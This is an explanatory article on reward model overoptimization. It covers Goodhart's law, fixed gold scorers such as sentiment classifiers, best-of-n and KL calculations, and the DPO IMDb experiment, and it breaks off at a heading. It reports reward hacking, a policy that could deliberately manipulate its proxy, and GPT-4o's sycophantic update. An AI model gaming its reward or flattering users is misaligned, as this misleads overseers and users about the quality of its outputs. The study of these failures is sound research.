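# Fixed gold scorers in the study of proxy objectives: what a sentiment classifier standing in for true quality can and cannot show

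## The problem of judging a proxy when true quality is unknown

Developers of language models usually cannot write down what makes an answer good. Instead, they collect people's judgements of answers, train a second model to imitate those judgements, and adjust the language model until its answers score highly on the second model. The imitation is never exact, so it overrates some bad answers. Training pushes the language model toward those answers, and past a certain point the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. To study it properly, they would need to know the true quality of every answer, which nobody does. They therefore choose a fixed function, such as a classifier that rates how positive a text is, and treat its output as true quality for the length of the experiment. This function is called the gold scorer. The proxy is the imperfect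 measure that training actually optimizes, usually a model trained on the gold scorer's labels.

### Goodhart's law

School league tables in Britain used to count how many exams a school's pupils passed at grade C or above. This was a reasonable rough measure of teaching, since a school that taught well would tend to get more passes. But once a school's standing depended on the count, schools concentrated on pupils at the border between D and C, because raising a pupil from D to C increased the count and raising one from C to A did not. The count could then improve while most pupils were taught no better than before.

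Goodhart's law is the general form of this problem, usually worded "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original point in 1975 about British monetary policy, and the familiar wording came later. C grades were linked to good teaching in schools that had no special reason to chase C grades. If schools are put under pressure to produce those grades, the link may no longer hold.

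*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies the law to proxies that are themselves learned models. In its example, longer answers were always better in the data a proxy learned from. The proxy may come to reward length itself, and optimization will then lengthen answers well past the point where that helps.

Overoptimization differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. A held-out test set catches overfitting because the training and test scores measure the same task. In overoptimization, Nathan Lambert points out in *Lecture 9* of a course on the subject, the model does get better at the proxy, even on new examples. The problem is what the proxy measures, so testing on more examples with the same proxy will not reveal it.

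### Tuning a language model on preferences

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) describe the procedure in a still recognizable form in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The policy, a term from reinforcement learning, is the language model whose outputs they want to improve. They start with a pretrained model, give it a prompt such as a news article to summarize, and sample several outputs.

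People then choose the output they like best. Ziegler and colleagues asked for choices because early trials had shown that people could not give consistent marks on an absolute scale. They showed labelers four outputs at a time to get more out of each reading of the prompt, though most later work uses pairs. Lambert stresses in *Lecture 8* that people can also often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves.

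The choices go into a reward model, a network that reads a text and returns a single number. The usual way to get from choices to numbers is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives texts A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

When the two scores are equal, the formula gives A a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead for A raises that chance to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The formula uses only differences between scores, so the scale has no natural zero.

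The developers then optimize the policy against the reward model. The simplest method is best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. *Measuring Goodhart's law*, an OpenAI post from April 2022, reports that even n = 4 brought a significant gain in human preference for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web. Reinforcement learning instead changes the policy's weights. The policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Ziegler and colleagues ran this loop for two million outputs in each training run.

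Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both shift the distribution of outputs away from the starting policy's, and Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far. To calculate it, each output from the optimized policy is scored by the logarithm of how many times more probable it is under that policy than under the starting one, and the scores are averaged over many outputs. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural. For example, a policy that behaves like the starting one, but keeps only outputs from a set the starting policy would hit once in a thousand tries, has a divergence of about 6.9 nats. KL divergence grows slowly with n in best-of-n, and OpenAI calculated that reaching 10 nats would require an n of around 60,000. In OpenAI's work on summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the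 true objective began to fall.

Developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty for KL divergence from the starting policy, so an output that policy would rarely produce needs a higher score to earn the same net reward. Ziegler and colleagues had several reasons for using the penalty. Their reward model was trained on outputs of the starting policy, so its scores could not be trusted on very different text. The penalty also kept outputs varied. In their tasks on writing style, where labelers judged only the style, it kept the text coherent and on topic. But developers cannot use the penalty to determine whether quality has risen or fallen within the distance it allows.

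### Why true quality is out of reach

When a reward model's average score climbs steadily through a training run, developers can ask people to compare outputs to find out whether quality improved too. Near an even split, 2,500 independent comparisons give a win rate with a standard error of one percentage point, which is about the precision needed to detect a modest change. Finding when quality peaked requires repeating this measurement throughout training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, evaluated their main training runs at about 47 points each. At 2,500 comparisons per point, one such run would need about 117,500 human judgements, nearly twice the 60,000 labels that Ziegler and colleagues used to train their largest summarization models. A study that varies the size of the reward model or the amount of data needs many runs. Gao and colleagues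 say this expense is why researchers had often seen overoptimization but never carefully measured it.

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a smaller contract for preference data as costing around $500,000, with deliveries spread over perhaps six weeks and much of the early data unusable. Each label costs more when the judge has to be an expert, such as a physician reviewing a draft clinical note.

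Human labels are also noisy. When Ziegler and colleagues each chose among four outputs, on sentiment and on summaries of Reddit posts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the labelers they had hired through Scale AI on only 38% of the sentiment questions, even though everyone was trying to apply the same instructions. Collecting more labels averages out random disagreement, but it costs more money.

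More labels will not average out a bias that the labelers share. In the summarization experiments, labelers preferred the tuned model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, even though the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Copying is easy to check, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers who looked mainly for it could work faster. They concluded that the labelers had been evaluating something other than the quality the researchers had in mind.

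The choice of which outputs to label also matters. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that are accurate on typical outputs but badly wrong on a few rare ones. Suppose a reward model overrates one kind of bad answer that appears once in a thousand outputs. Someone who reviews 500 outputs has about a 60% chance of seeing no example of it, and the reward model will appear accurate. Strong optimization can still make that kind of answer common because the reward model overrates it. Labeling the optimized policy's own outputs would expose the mistake, but each round requires more annotation and another training run.

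These problems can combine in a released product. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI shipped an update that made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, endorse nearly anything users told it. OpenAI withdrew the update three days later. In Lambert's account, a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes had outweighed the other rewards in training. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in A/B tests preferred the new version. This human approval was plentiful but misleading. Some expert testers had said the model felt off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

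### Declaring a scorer true

Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by replacing the human labelers with a large reward model, while keeping the rest of the preference-tuning procedure. This gold scorer compares pairs of outputs, and a smaller reward model, the proxy, is trained on those comparisons. Optimization uses only the proxy. The experimenters can then score the same outputs with the gold scorer as often as they like. Because they define the gold score as true quality, they don't have to account for a judge's fatigue, bias or haste. Gold scores are also far cheaper than human judgments. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) evaluated its proxies on 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each, which required more than a million gold scores.

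Fixed gold scorers began as a way to check a method. In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues tried their procedure on a mock labeler, a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews, before turning to real people. In 2022 Gao and colleagues studied overoptimization itself, using a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and proxies of 3 million to 3 billion, and fitted curves to the rise and fall of the gold score. By September 2026 Aouad and colleagues were using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, to label up to 300,000 comparisons for proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Other 2026 studies used both smaller and larger gold models. Wang, Du and colleagues, in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, average two gold models of 8 billion parameters each, while *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* uses gpt-oss-120b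 as its gold judge. The simulated labeler in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) is built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, in the hope that a judge far more complex than the policies will behave more like people.

A bigger or better-trained gold scorer may match people's judgments more closely, but its scores still count as true quality only because the experiment defines them that way. A gold-scorer experiment by itself measures the gap between the proxy and the gold scorer, but not the separate gap between the gold scorer and true quality. The example in the last row comes from the study by Raychev and colleagues, in which language models judge short stories.

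| | Proxy–gold gap | Gold–human gap |
|---|---|---|
| What it compares | The proxy's score and the gold score of the same outputs, on a common scale | What the gold scorer rewards and what people would judge good |
| Where it comes from | The proxy learned from a limited number of gold labels, on outputs that may differ from those optimization reaches | The gold scorer is itself an imperfect model of what people value |
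| How to measure it | Run both scorers on the outputs | Ask people about the outputs |
| Does the experiment measure it? | Yes, at any stage of optimization | No, unless the researchers add a human study |
| Example from Raychev and colleagues | Judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters against a gold judge of 32 billion | The gold judge against readers of the stories |

The gold judge in that example was trained on Reddit votes, and it agrees with the votes on 79% of held-out story pairs. People wrote all of those stories, so the 79% figure does not show how well the judge would match readers' rankings of stories that a policy produces after heavy optimization. Raychev and colleagues therefore present their main ranking as relative to the gold judge and do not claim that it holds for human-judged quality in general.

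The gap between a proxy and the gold scorer can be small while the gap between the gold scorer and true quality is large, or the reverse. A proxy that reproduced a sentiment classifier perfectly would have no proxy–gold gap, but a policy trained against it could still write uniformly cheerful prose that people don't want to read. Gao and colleagues point to a related mismatch between the labels real people give and what they intend, and they call its absence from their experiments the main limitation of the work.

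## How a known gold scorer makes the gap measurable

In a gold-scorer experiment, researchers have to keep the gold scores away from the optimizer, because a policy trained directly on them would not be optimizing a proxy.

### The procedure

Gao and colleagues ran their experiment in six steps.

1. Fix the gold scorer. The researchers choose a function and never update it.
2. Sample pairs. The starting policy, in their case a GPT-3 model tuned on human-written demonstrations, writes two outputs for the same prompt.
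3. Label the pairs. The gold scorer rates both outputs, and the researchers record the higher-scoring one as preferred. Gao and colleagues also tried drawing the winner at random, but the results were noisier. They made 100,000 comparisons and held back a tenth of them for testing.
4. Train the proxy. It learns from which output won each pair, and never from the gold scores themselves.
5. Optimize against the proxy alone, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero in most of their reinforcement learning runs, so nothing in the reward held the policy near its starting point.
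6. Score the outputs with both scorers at many stages of optimization, and average over many prompts.

The curve is smooth only when scores are averaged over many prompts, because the gold score on a single prompt varies erratically. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The first sample was a ramble about mussels, with a proxy score of −0.19 and a gold score of −0.52. The best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55.

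Gao and colleagues plot that curve against KL divergence, which for best-of-n they calculate without measuring anything:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from ranking outputs by their proxy percentile u, which runs from 0 to 1. A single sample from the starting policy is equally likely to land at any percentile. The best of n samples lands at or below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at that percentile by this same factor. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor over best-of-n samples, which is log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u). The average of log u is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

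The derivation treats percentiles as continuous, as if no output ever came up twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the true divergence. It is accurate when every output is so improbable that n samples rarely contain a repeat, as with long free-form answers. It can overestimate the divergence badly when there are few possible outputs. If a policy has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

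### Three outputs

A policy with only three possible outputs can reproduce the rise and fall in gold score. It gives a bad answer once in fifty tries and a good or middling answer the rest of the time.

| Output | Starting probability | Gold score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Middling | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy correctly puts the good answer above the middling one. Its only ranking mistake is to put the bad answer slightly above both.

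Best-of-n returns the middling answer only if all n samples are middling, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. It returns the bad answer whenever at least one sample is bad, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ. In all other cases it returns the good answer. The mean scores follow from these probabilities.

| n | Good | Middling | Bad | Mean gold | Mean proxy | KL by formula | True KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
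| 1 | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.743 | 0.552 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 86.5% | 5.8% | 7.8% | 0.844 | 0.613 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 16 | 72.4% | under 0.1% | 27.6% | 0.762 | 0.626 | 1.84 | 1.01 |
| 64 | 27.4% | under 0.1% | 72.6% | 0.537 | 0.635 | 3.17 | 2.45 |

Up to n = 4, selection mostly replaces middling answers with good ones, and both scores rise. After that, few middling answers are left, so more samples mainly replace good answers with bad ones. Each of these replacements raises the proxy score by 0.02 and lowers the gold score by 0.5. The mean proxy score rises throughout, while the mean gold score peaks at n = 4 and from n = 19 is lower than it was before any optimization.

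The last two columns show how loose the divergence formula is with so few outputs. Even a policy that always gave the bad answer would make it only 50 times more probable, so the true divergence cannot exceed log 50, about 3.91 nats. The formula passes that value near n = 135.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can produce the same pattern. The optimal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(proxy score/λ), where λ is the weight of the penalty, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With λ = 0.05, the three-output policy reaches a mean gold score of 0.857. When λ falls to 0.005, the bad answer gets 69% of the probability and the mean gold score drops to 0.555. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the change in mean gold score equals the covariance, over the starting policy's outputs, between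 the gold score and the factor that multiplies each output's probability. Optimization therefore helps as long as the outputs it makes more common tend to have high gold scores.

### Putting the two scores on a common scale

Subtracting one column of the table from the other would give a misleading gap. At n = 16, the mean proxy score is still 0.136 below the mean gold score, which would suggest that the proxy underrates the outputs, even though the gold score has already lost most of its earlier gain. The proxy's scale has no natural zero, so adding 5 to every proxy score would change the gap by 5 without making the reward model any better or worse. Gao and colleagues remove this offset by shifting each scorer's scores so that the starting policy averages zero.

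The two scores are still in different units after that. At n = 4 the gold score has gained 0.101 and the proxy score 0.062, but the proxy scores also vary less. Under the starting policy their standard deviation is 0.070, against 0.156 for the gold scores. Dividing each gain by the standard deviation of the corresponding scores gives a usable comparison.

| n | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Proxy–gold gap |
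|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 1.05 | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| 64 | 1.17 | −1.32 | 2.49 |

Gao and colleagues choose the units differently, scaling the gold scores to a variance of 1. The proxy's training labels record a narrow win and an overwhelming one in the same way, so its margins don't match the gold scorer's. Gao and colleagues therefore multiply the proxy's scores by the constant that best reproduces the gold scorer's win probabilities on held-out pairs. This rescaling can't correct every mismatch. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that comparisons show which output is better but not by how much, and that the difference between proxy and gold scores can grow without limit even when the proxy fits its comparisons perfectly.

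Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use a cleaner scale, on which the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. They can find both policies because they study small artificial environments that a computer can solve exactly, but nobody can find them for a language model.

The size of the gap thus depends partly on the scale the experimenters choose. Shifting the gold scores or multiplying them by a positive constant still leaves their peak at n = 4. A study's claim about where quality began to fall is therefore more robust than its claim about how wide the gap became.

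### What noise alone can do

The simplest account of a proxy's error treats it as random noise, so that the proxy score equals the gold score plus an independent error. Choosing the output with the highest proxy score then favors outputs whose errors happen to raise their scores, as well as outputs that are good. Gao and colleagues calculate how much of the gain in proxy score is also a gain in gold score in this case.

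Suppose that gold scores and errors both follow normal distributions, and measure each from its own mean. The aim is to predict the gold score from the proxy score, using some multiple k of the proxy score. The covariance between the proxy score and the prediction error, gold − k × proxy, is

Var(gold) − k × (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

It is zero when k = Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)). For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance means independence, so with this k the prediction error averages zero at every proxy score. Putting the means back gives

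E[gold | proxy] = mean gold + (proxy − mean proxy) × Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the noise has the same variance as the gold scores, half of the gain in proxy score carries over to the gold score. Suppose the gold scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The output with the highest proxy score out of 16 then has an average proxy score of about 2.50 and an average gold score of 1.25. For the best of 64, the figures are 3.31 and 1.66. The gap widens as the number of outputs, n, grows, but the gold score keeps rising. More noise shrinks the fraction that carries over but can't make it negative, so even if the noise has nine times the variance of the gold scores, the average gold score still rises from 0.56 at n = 16 to 0.74 at n = 64.

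The straight-line formula requires normal gold scores. The weaker conclusion does not: with independent Gaussian noise, a higher proxy score never lowers the expected gold score, whatever the distribution of gold scores. Since the gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments did peak and fall, they concluded that the noise must violate the formula's assumptions or that something else was going wrong. (This noise is an error in the proxy's scores. Label noise, meaning wrong entries in the training comparisons, is a separate matter.)

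Independent noise with a differently shaped distribution can make gold scores fall as proxy scores rise. Suppose the proxy is exactly right for 99% of outputs, and a glitch adds 10 points to the other 1% regardless of their quality. If gold scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, an output with a proxy score of 3 almost certainly has a gold score of 3. An output with a proxy score of 10 is almost certainly a glitch, and its expected gold score is about 0. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove more generally, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, that the tail of the error distribution determines whether optimizing too hard is useless for the true goal or harmful to it.

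### Four versions of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a proxy can fail under optimization pressure, and Gao and colleagues use these categories to interpret their results.

In regressional Goodhart, the gap between the proxy and true quality comes from noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone: the tallest candidates will be better than average, but not as good as their height suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It does limited harm to someone choosing outputs, because under the normal model the output with the highest proxy score still has the highest expected quality, even though the score overstates that quality.

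In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The proxy may be a simplification that is close enough over the ordinary range, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can measure and the readings come out too low. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that extremal failures are harder to foresee because they involve a sharp change.

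The bad answer in the three-output example is a small case of extremal Goodhart. It appears in only about 4% of pairs from the starting policy, so a proxy trained on those pairs is trained on few examples of it. Best-of-64 then returns it most of the time. Gao and colleagues expect that extremal Goodhart caused most of the decline in their gold scores.

Causal Goodhart arises when someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Scores on two school tests may be correlated partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher drills all the pupils in test-taking, they no longer differ in that skill, and a pupil's score on one test predicts the other less well. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be longer. A proxy that rewards length will then favor long answers that contain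 no more information. Gao and colleagues expect this effect to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data.

The two papers classify these failures slightly differently. Manheim and Garrabrant reserve the causal label for interventions. Best-of-n doesn't intervene because it only selects among outputs the policy would have generated anyway, so on their usage its length problem would be regressional or extremal. Reinforcement learning changes how the policy generates text, so it could produce the causal kind.

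Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a story in which the British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the reward. In a gold-scorer experiment, the equivalent would be a policy that deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do this, and warned that their fitted curves might not hold for models that could.

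Karwowski and colleagues show that the gold score can fall without noise or learning errors, so a fall alone does not identify the cause. In small environments such as grid mazes, where they knew the true reward exactly, they made proxies by blending it with a random reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments.

Their explanation is geometric. The set of possible policies, described by how often each takes each action in each state, forms a solid with flat faces, and each reward increases at a constant rate in its own direction through the solid. If the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving straight toward more proxy reward also increases the true reward. But once the policy reaches a face, it can only increase the proxy further by moving along that face, which may decrease the true reward.

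The three-output policies form a triangle with one corner for each answer. Best-of-n follows a similar course inside it, first moving away from the middling corner, mainly toward the good one because good answers are so common. Once it nears the edge between good and bad, it can gain more proxy score only by moving along that edge toward bad.

### Overfitting and reward hacking

Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of examples and the goal is the score on all examples. The proxy in the three-output example has not overfitted. When two answers from the starting policy differ, it picks the one with the higher gold score 92% of the time, and it would do as well on any number of new pairs. But in best-of-64 output, nearly every pair of different answers contains one good and one bad answer, and the proxy gets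 all of those pairs wrong.

"Reward hacking" is a looser term for optimizing a proxy in a way that leads to poor results on the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave it a first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from some policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

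One of their examples is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen, the pair of rewards is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms.

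This standard becomes almost impossible to meet once policies can act at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that over all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. In the three-output example, suppose someone corrects the proxy's ranking of the answers by cutting the bad answer's score from 0.64 to 0.20. A policy that gives the good answer half the time and the bad answer half the time has a mean gold score of 0.65 and a mean proxy score of 0.41. A policy that always gives the middling answer has a gold score of 0.60 and a proxy score of 0.48. Switching from the mixture to the middling answer raises the proxy score and lowers the gold score, so the corrected proxy is still hackable. Yet best-of-n with this proxy would never do any damage, because it uses only the order of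 the scores, which is now correct.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. The definition counts even policies that optimization would never reach. They give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. Its proxy is still hackable under their definition, because a policy with a low dishwashing score and an enormous true reward is possible.

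Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a definition of reward hacking closer to how people choose proxies in practice. A designer usually has some ordinary behavior in mind and picks a measure that works for it. Their definition therefore requires a proxy to correlate positively with the true reward under a base policy, which for a language model is the starting policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulation, average speed was a good proxy for short journeys under normal human driving. The optimized policy had self-driving cars block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than the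 one by Skalse and colleagues.

In the three-output example, the original proxy correlates at 0.88 with the gold score under the starting policy, so it easily qualifies as a proxy. Overoptimization begins after n = 4, when the gold score starts to fall. Reward hacking, as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, begins only at n = 19, when the gold score drops below its starting value. Best-of-16 loses most of the available improvement but does not count as reward hacking.

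Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on how badly things can go. With both gains in standard deviations under the base policy,

gold gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of distance from the base policy. It equals the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one, averaged over the optimized policy's outputs, minus 1. It gives much more weight than KL divergence does to outputs that were very rare under the base policy. In the three-output example, χ² is 0.83 at n = 4, 3.9 at n = 16 and 25.5 at n = 64. The inequality guarantees a gold gain of at least 0.50 at n = 4, where the actual gain is 0.65, and at least 0.12 at n = 16, where the actual gain is barely higher. At n = 64 the bound is −1.41, so it does not guarantee any improvement. A high correlation under the base policy therefore gives protection only for policies that stay fairly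 close to it. A developer without a gold scorer would have to estimate r from human judgements.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested their definition of hacking on a language model, with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Optimizing the proxy without a penalty cut the median true reward from 16.37 to 9.16, which counts as hacking. In their other environments, they also trained a policy directly on the true reward to see how well a policy could do. They skipped this for the language model because they had found that a policy could hack the large reward model too, given enough optimization. That kind of failure cannot count as hacking under their definition while the large reward model serves as the true reward.

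## Sentiment classifiers in the role of true quality

A sentiment classifier is about the simplest gold scorer a researcher can choose. It takes a text and returns the probability that the text is positive. Product and film reviews usually come with ratings, so researchers can train a classifier on those ratings without hiring labelers. They can also download one that is already trained.

### The mock sentiment task

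Ziegler and colleagues trained a small six-layer classifier on a sample of Amazon reviews, half of them positive and half negative. They used its log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), as the reward, where p is the probability that the text is positive. A text with p = 50% scores 0, one with p = 99% scores about 4.6, and one with p = 99.97% scores about 8. Log odds keep rising as p approaches 1, whereas a policy rewarded with p itself would gain almost nothing by moving from 99% to 99.97%.

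The policy was a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, first tuned on a collection of books. It received an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote 24 more, and the classifier scored the excerpt and continuation together. A simulated human compared continuations and always picked the one with the higher score, so the comparisons contain no label noise. If the learned reward model falls short, the cause must be too few comparisons or a fault in how it learned from them.

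To find out how many queries to this labeler they would need, Ziegler and colleagues trained some policies directly on the classifier's score and others on a reward model trained on a limited number of the classifier's choices. They set a target KL divergence of 8 nats for all runs, with five random seeds each. With 20,000 to 60,000 queries, the policies trained on the reward model scored nearly as high on the classifier as those trained directly on it. Early in training, policies sometimes improved faster with the learned reward model.

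The task included a KL limit. Without it, the policy wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily" and averaged about +8 in log odds. Adding a bonus for varied output did not help. When the classifier is the gold scorer, these strings count as excellent text. Even with the limit, labelers preferred a policy trained on real human choices to the one trained on the classifier in 77% of contexts.

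### The best policy for a known reward

When the reward is known, researchers can work out how well any policy could possibly do. Let ρ(y|x) be the probability that the starting policy writes y after the excerpt x, and let r(x, y) be the reward. The policy that maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from ρ is

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible continuations. This is the same reweighting as in the three-output example, with the penalty weight written β instead of λ.

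Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r = β log(π*/ρ) + β log Z(x). For any policy π, the quantity to maximize is the average of r − β log(π/ρ) over that policy's outputs. Substituting for r turns it into

β log Z(x) − β KL(π, π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when two distributions are identical, so the maximum lies at π = π*.

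With log odds as the reward, e^r is the odds that the text is positive. At β = 1, the optimal policy therefore multiplies each continuation's starting probability by those odds and rescales. Suppose the starting policy writes a cheerful continuation with log odds of +2 a tenth of the time and a gloomy one with log odds of −2 the rest of the time.

| β | Share of cheerful continuations | Mean log odds | KL divergence (nats) |
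|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10% | −1.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 45% | −0.20 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 86% | 1.43 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 99.7% | 1.99 | 2.28 |

No policy can have a higher mean reward than an optimal policy at the same KL divergence, because it would then score higher on the objective that the optimal policy maximizes. The optimal policies for all values of β form a frontier when plotted, and a trained policy's distance below it measures how much more reward training could have achieved at the same KL divergence.

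For a real language model, Z(x) has too many terms to add up. GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens at each step, so there are more than 10^112 possible 24-token continuations. Ziegler and colleagues instead estimated the frontier by drawing many continuations from the starting policy, weighting each one by e^(r/β), and taking the weighted average of the rewards. A sample of one cheerful and nine gloomy continuations would give 1.43 at β = 1, the same as in the table.

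The estimate requires too many samples when the optimal policy is far from the starting one. At 10 nats, a typical output of the optimal policy is around 22,000 times more probable than it was under the starting policy, so a few thousand samples could easily miss the outputs that the optimal policy favors. The trained policies kept gaining reward at divergences where Ziegler and colleagues could no longer estimate the optimum.

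Where they could make the comparison, their policies fell well short of the optimum after the usual two million continuations. Longer training closed most of the gap, so the KL limit had allowed more reward than the optimizer had reached. With human judges, the researchers could not have told whether a policy did poorly because the reward model was inaccurate or because training had stopped too early.

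### The IMDb experiment

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the optimal policy into a training method. Rearranged as in the proof, it expresses the reward through the policy. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x), which nobody can compute, cancels:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[log(π(A)/ρ(A)) − log(π(B)/ρ(B))])).

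Direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. It needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The policy also serves as a reward model. Its score for a text is β times the logarithm of the text's current probability divided by its probability before training.

Rafailov and colleagues needed a task with a known true reward to test whether DPO gets more true reward than older methods at a given KL divergence. They had the policy complete IMDb film reviews and used SiEBERT, a public sentiment classifier, as the ground truth. For the policy, they used GPT-2-large, first tuned on IMDb reviews, because the usual smaller models had produced poor text and somewhat inaccurate rewards.

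The tuned policy generated four completions for each of 25,000 review openings, which were 2 to 8 tokens long. Four completions form six pairs, so 100,000 classifier scores produced 150,000 labeled comparisons. In each pair, the preferred completion was the one the classifier gave the higher probability of being positive.

Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO mainly with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this kind of tuning. They ran PPO both on a reward model trained on the same pairs and on the classifier's score. They also tried simpler methods, such as training the policy to imitate the preferred completions. To see how each method performed at different distances from the starting policy, they varied its settings, with KL targets from 3 to 12 for PPO and β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO. They trained all 22 runs to convergence and measured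 the average classifier score and the KL divergence on test prompts every 100 steps.

Direct Preference Optimization plotted reward against KL divergence from the starting policy because a high reward alone proves little when a method can get it by drifting further from that policy. DPO had the highest reward at every KL divergence. It beat PPO even when PPO received the classifier's own scores, and even after the researchers tuned that version further.

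PPO trained directly on the classifier's score has no proxy error, so its shortfall against DPO must come from the optimization. Without that run, readers could have attributed DPO's lead to a better estimate of the reward. The ranking may still be specific to the task. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 comparison in which PPO consistently outperformed DPO on tasks such as dialogue and code generation.

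Rafailov and colleagues plotted the true reward but not the learned reward model's score, so their plot ranks the methods but doesn't show how far any proxy had drifted from the classifier. They left the question of how overoptimization appears under DPO to future work.

### Three designs

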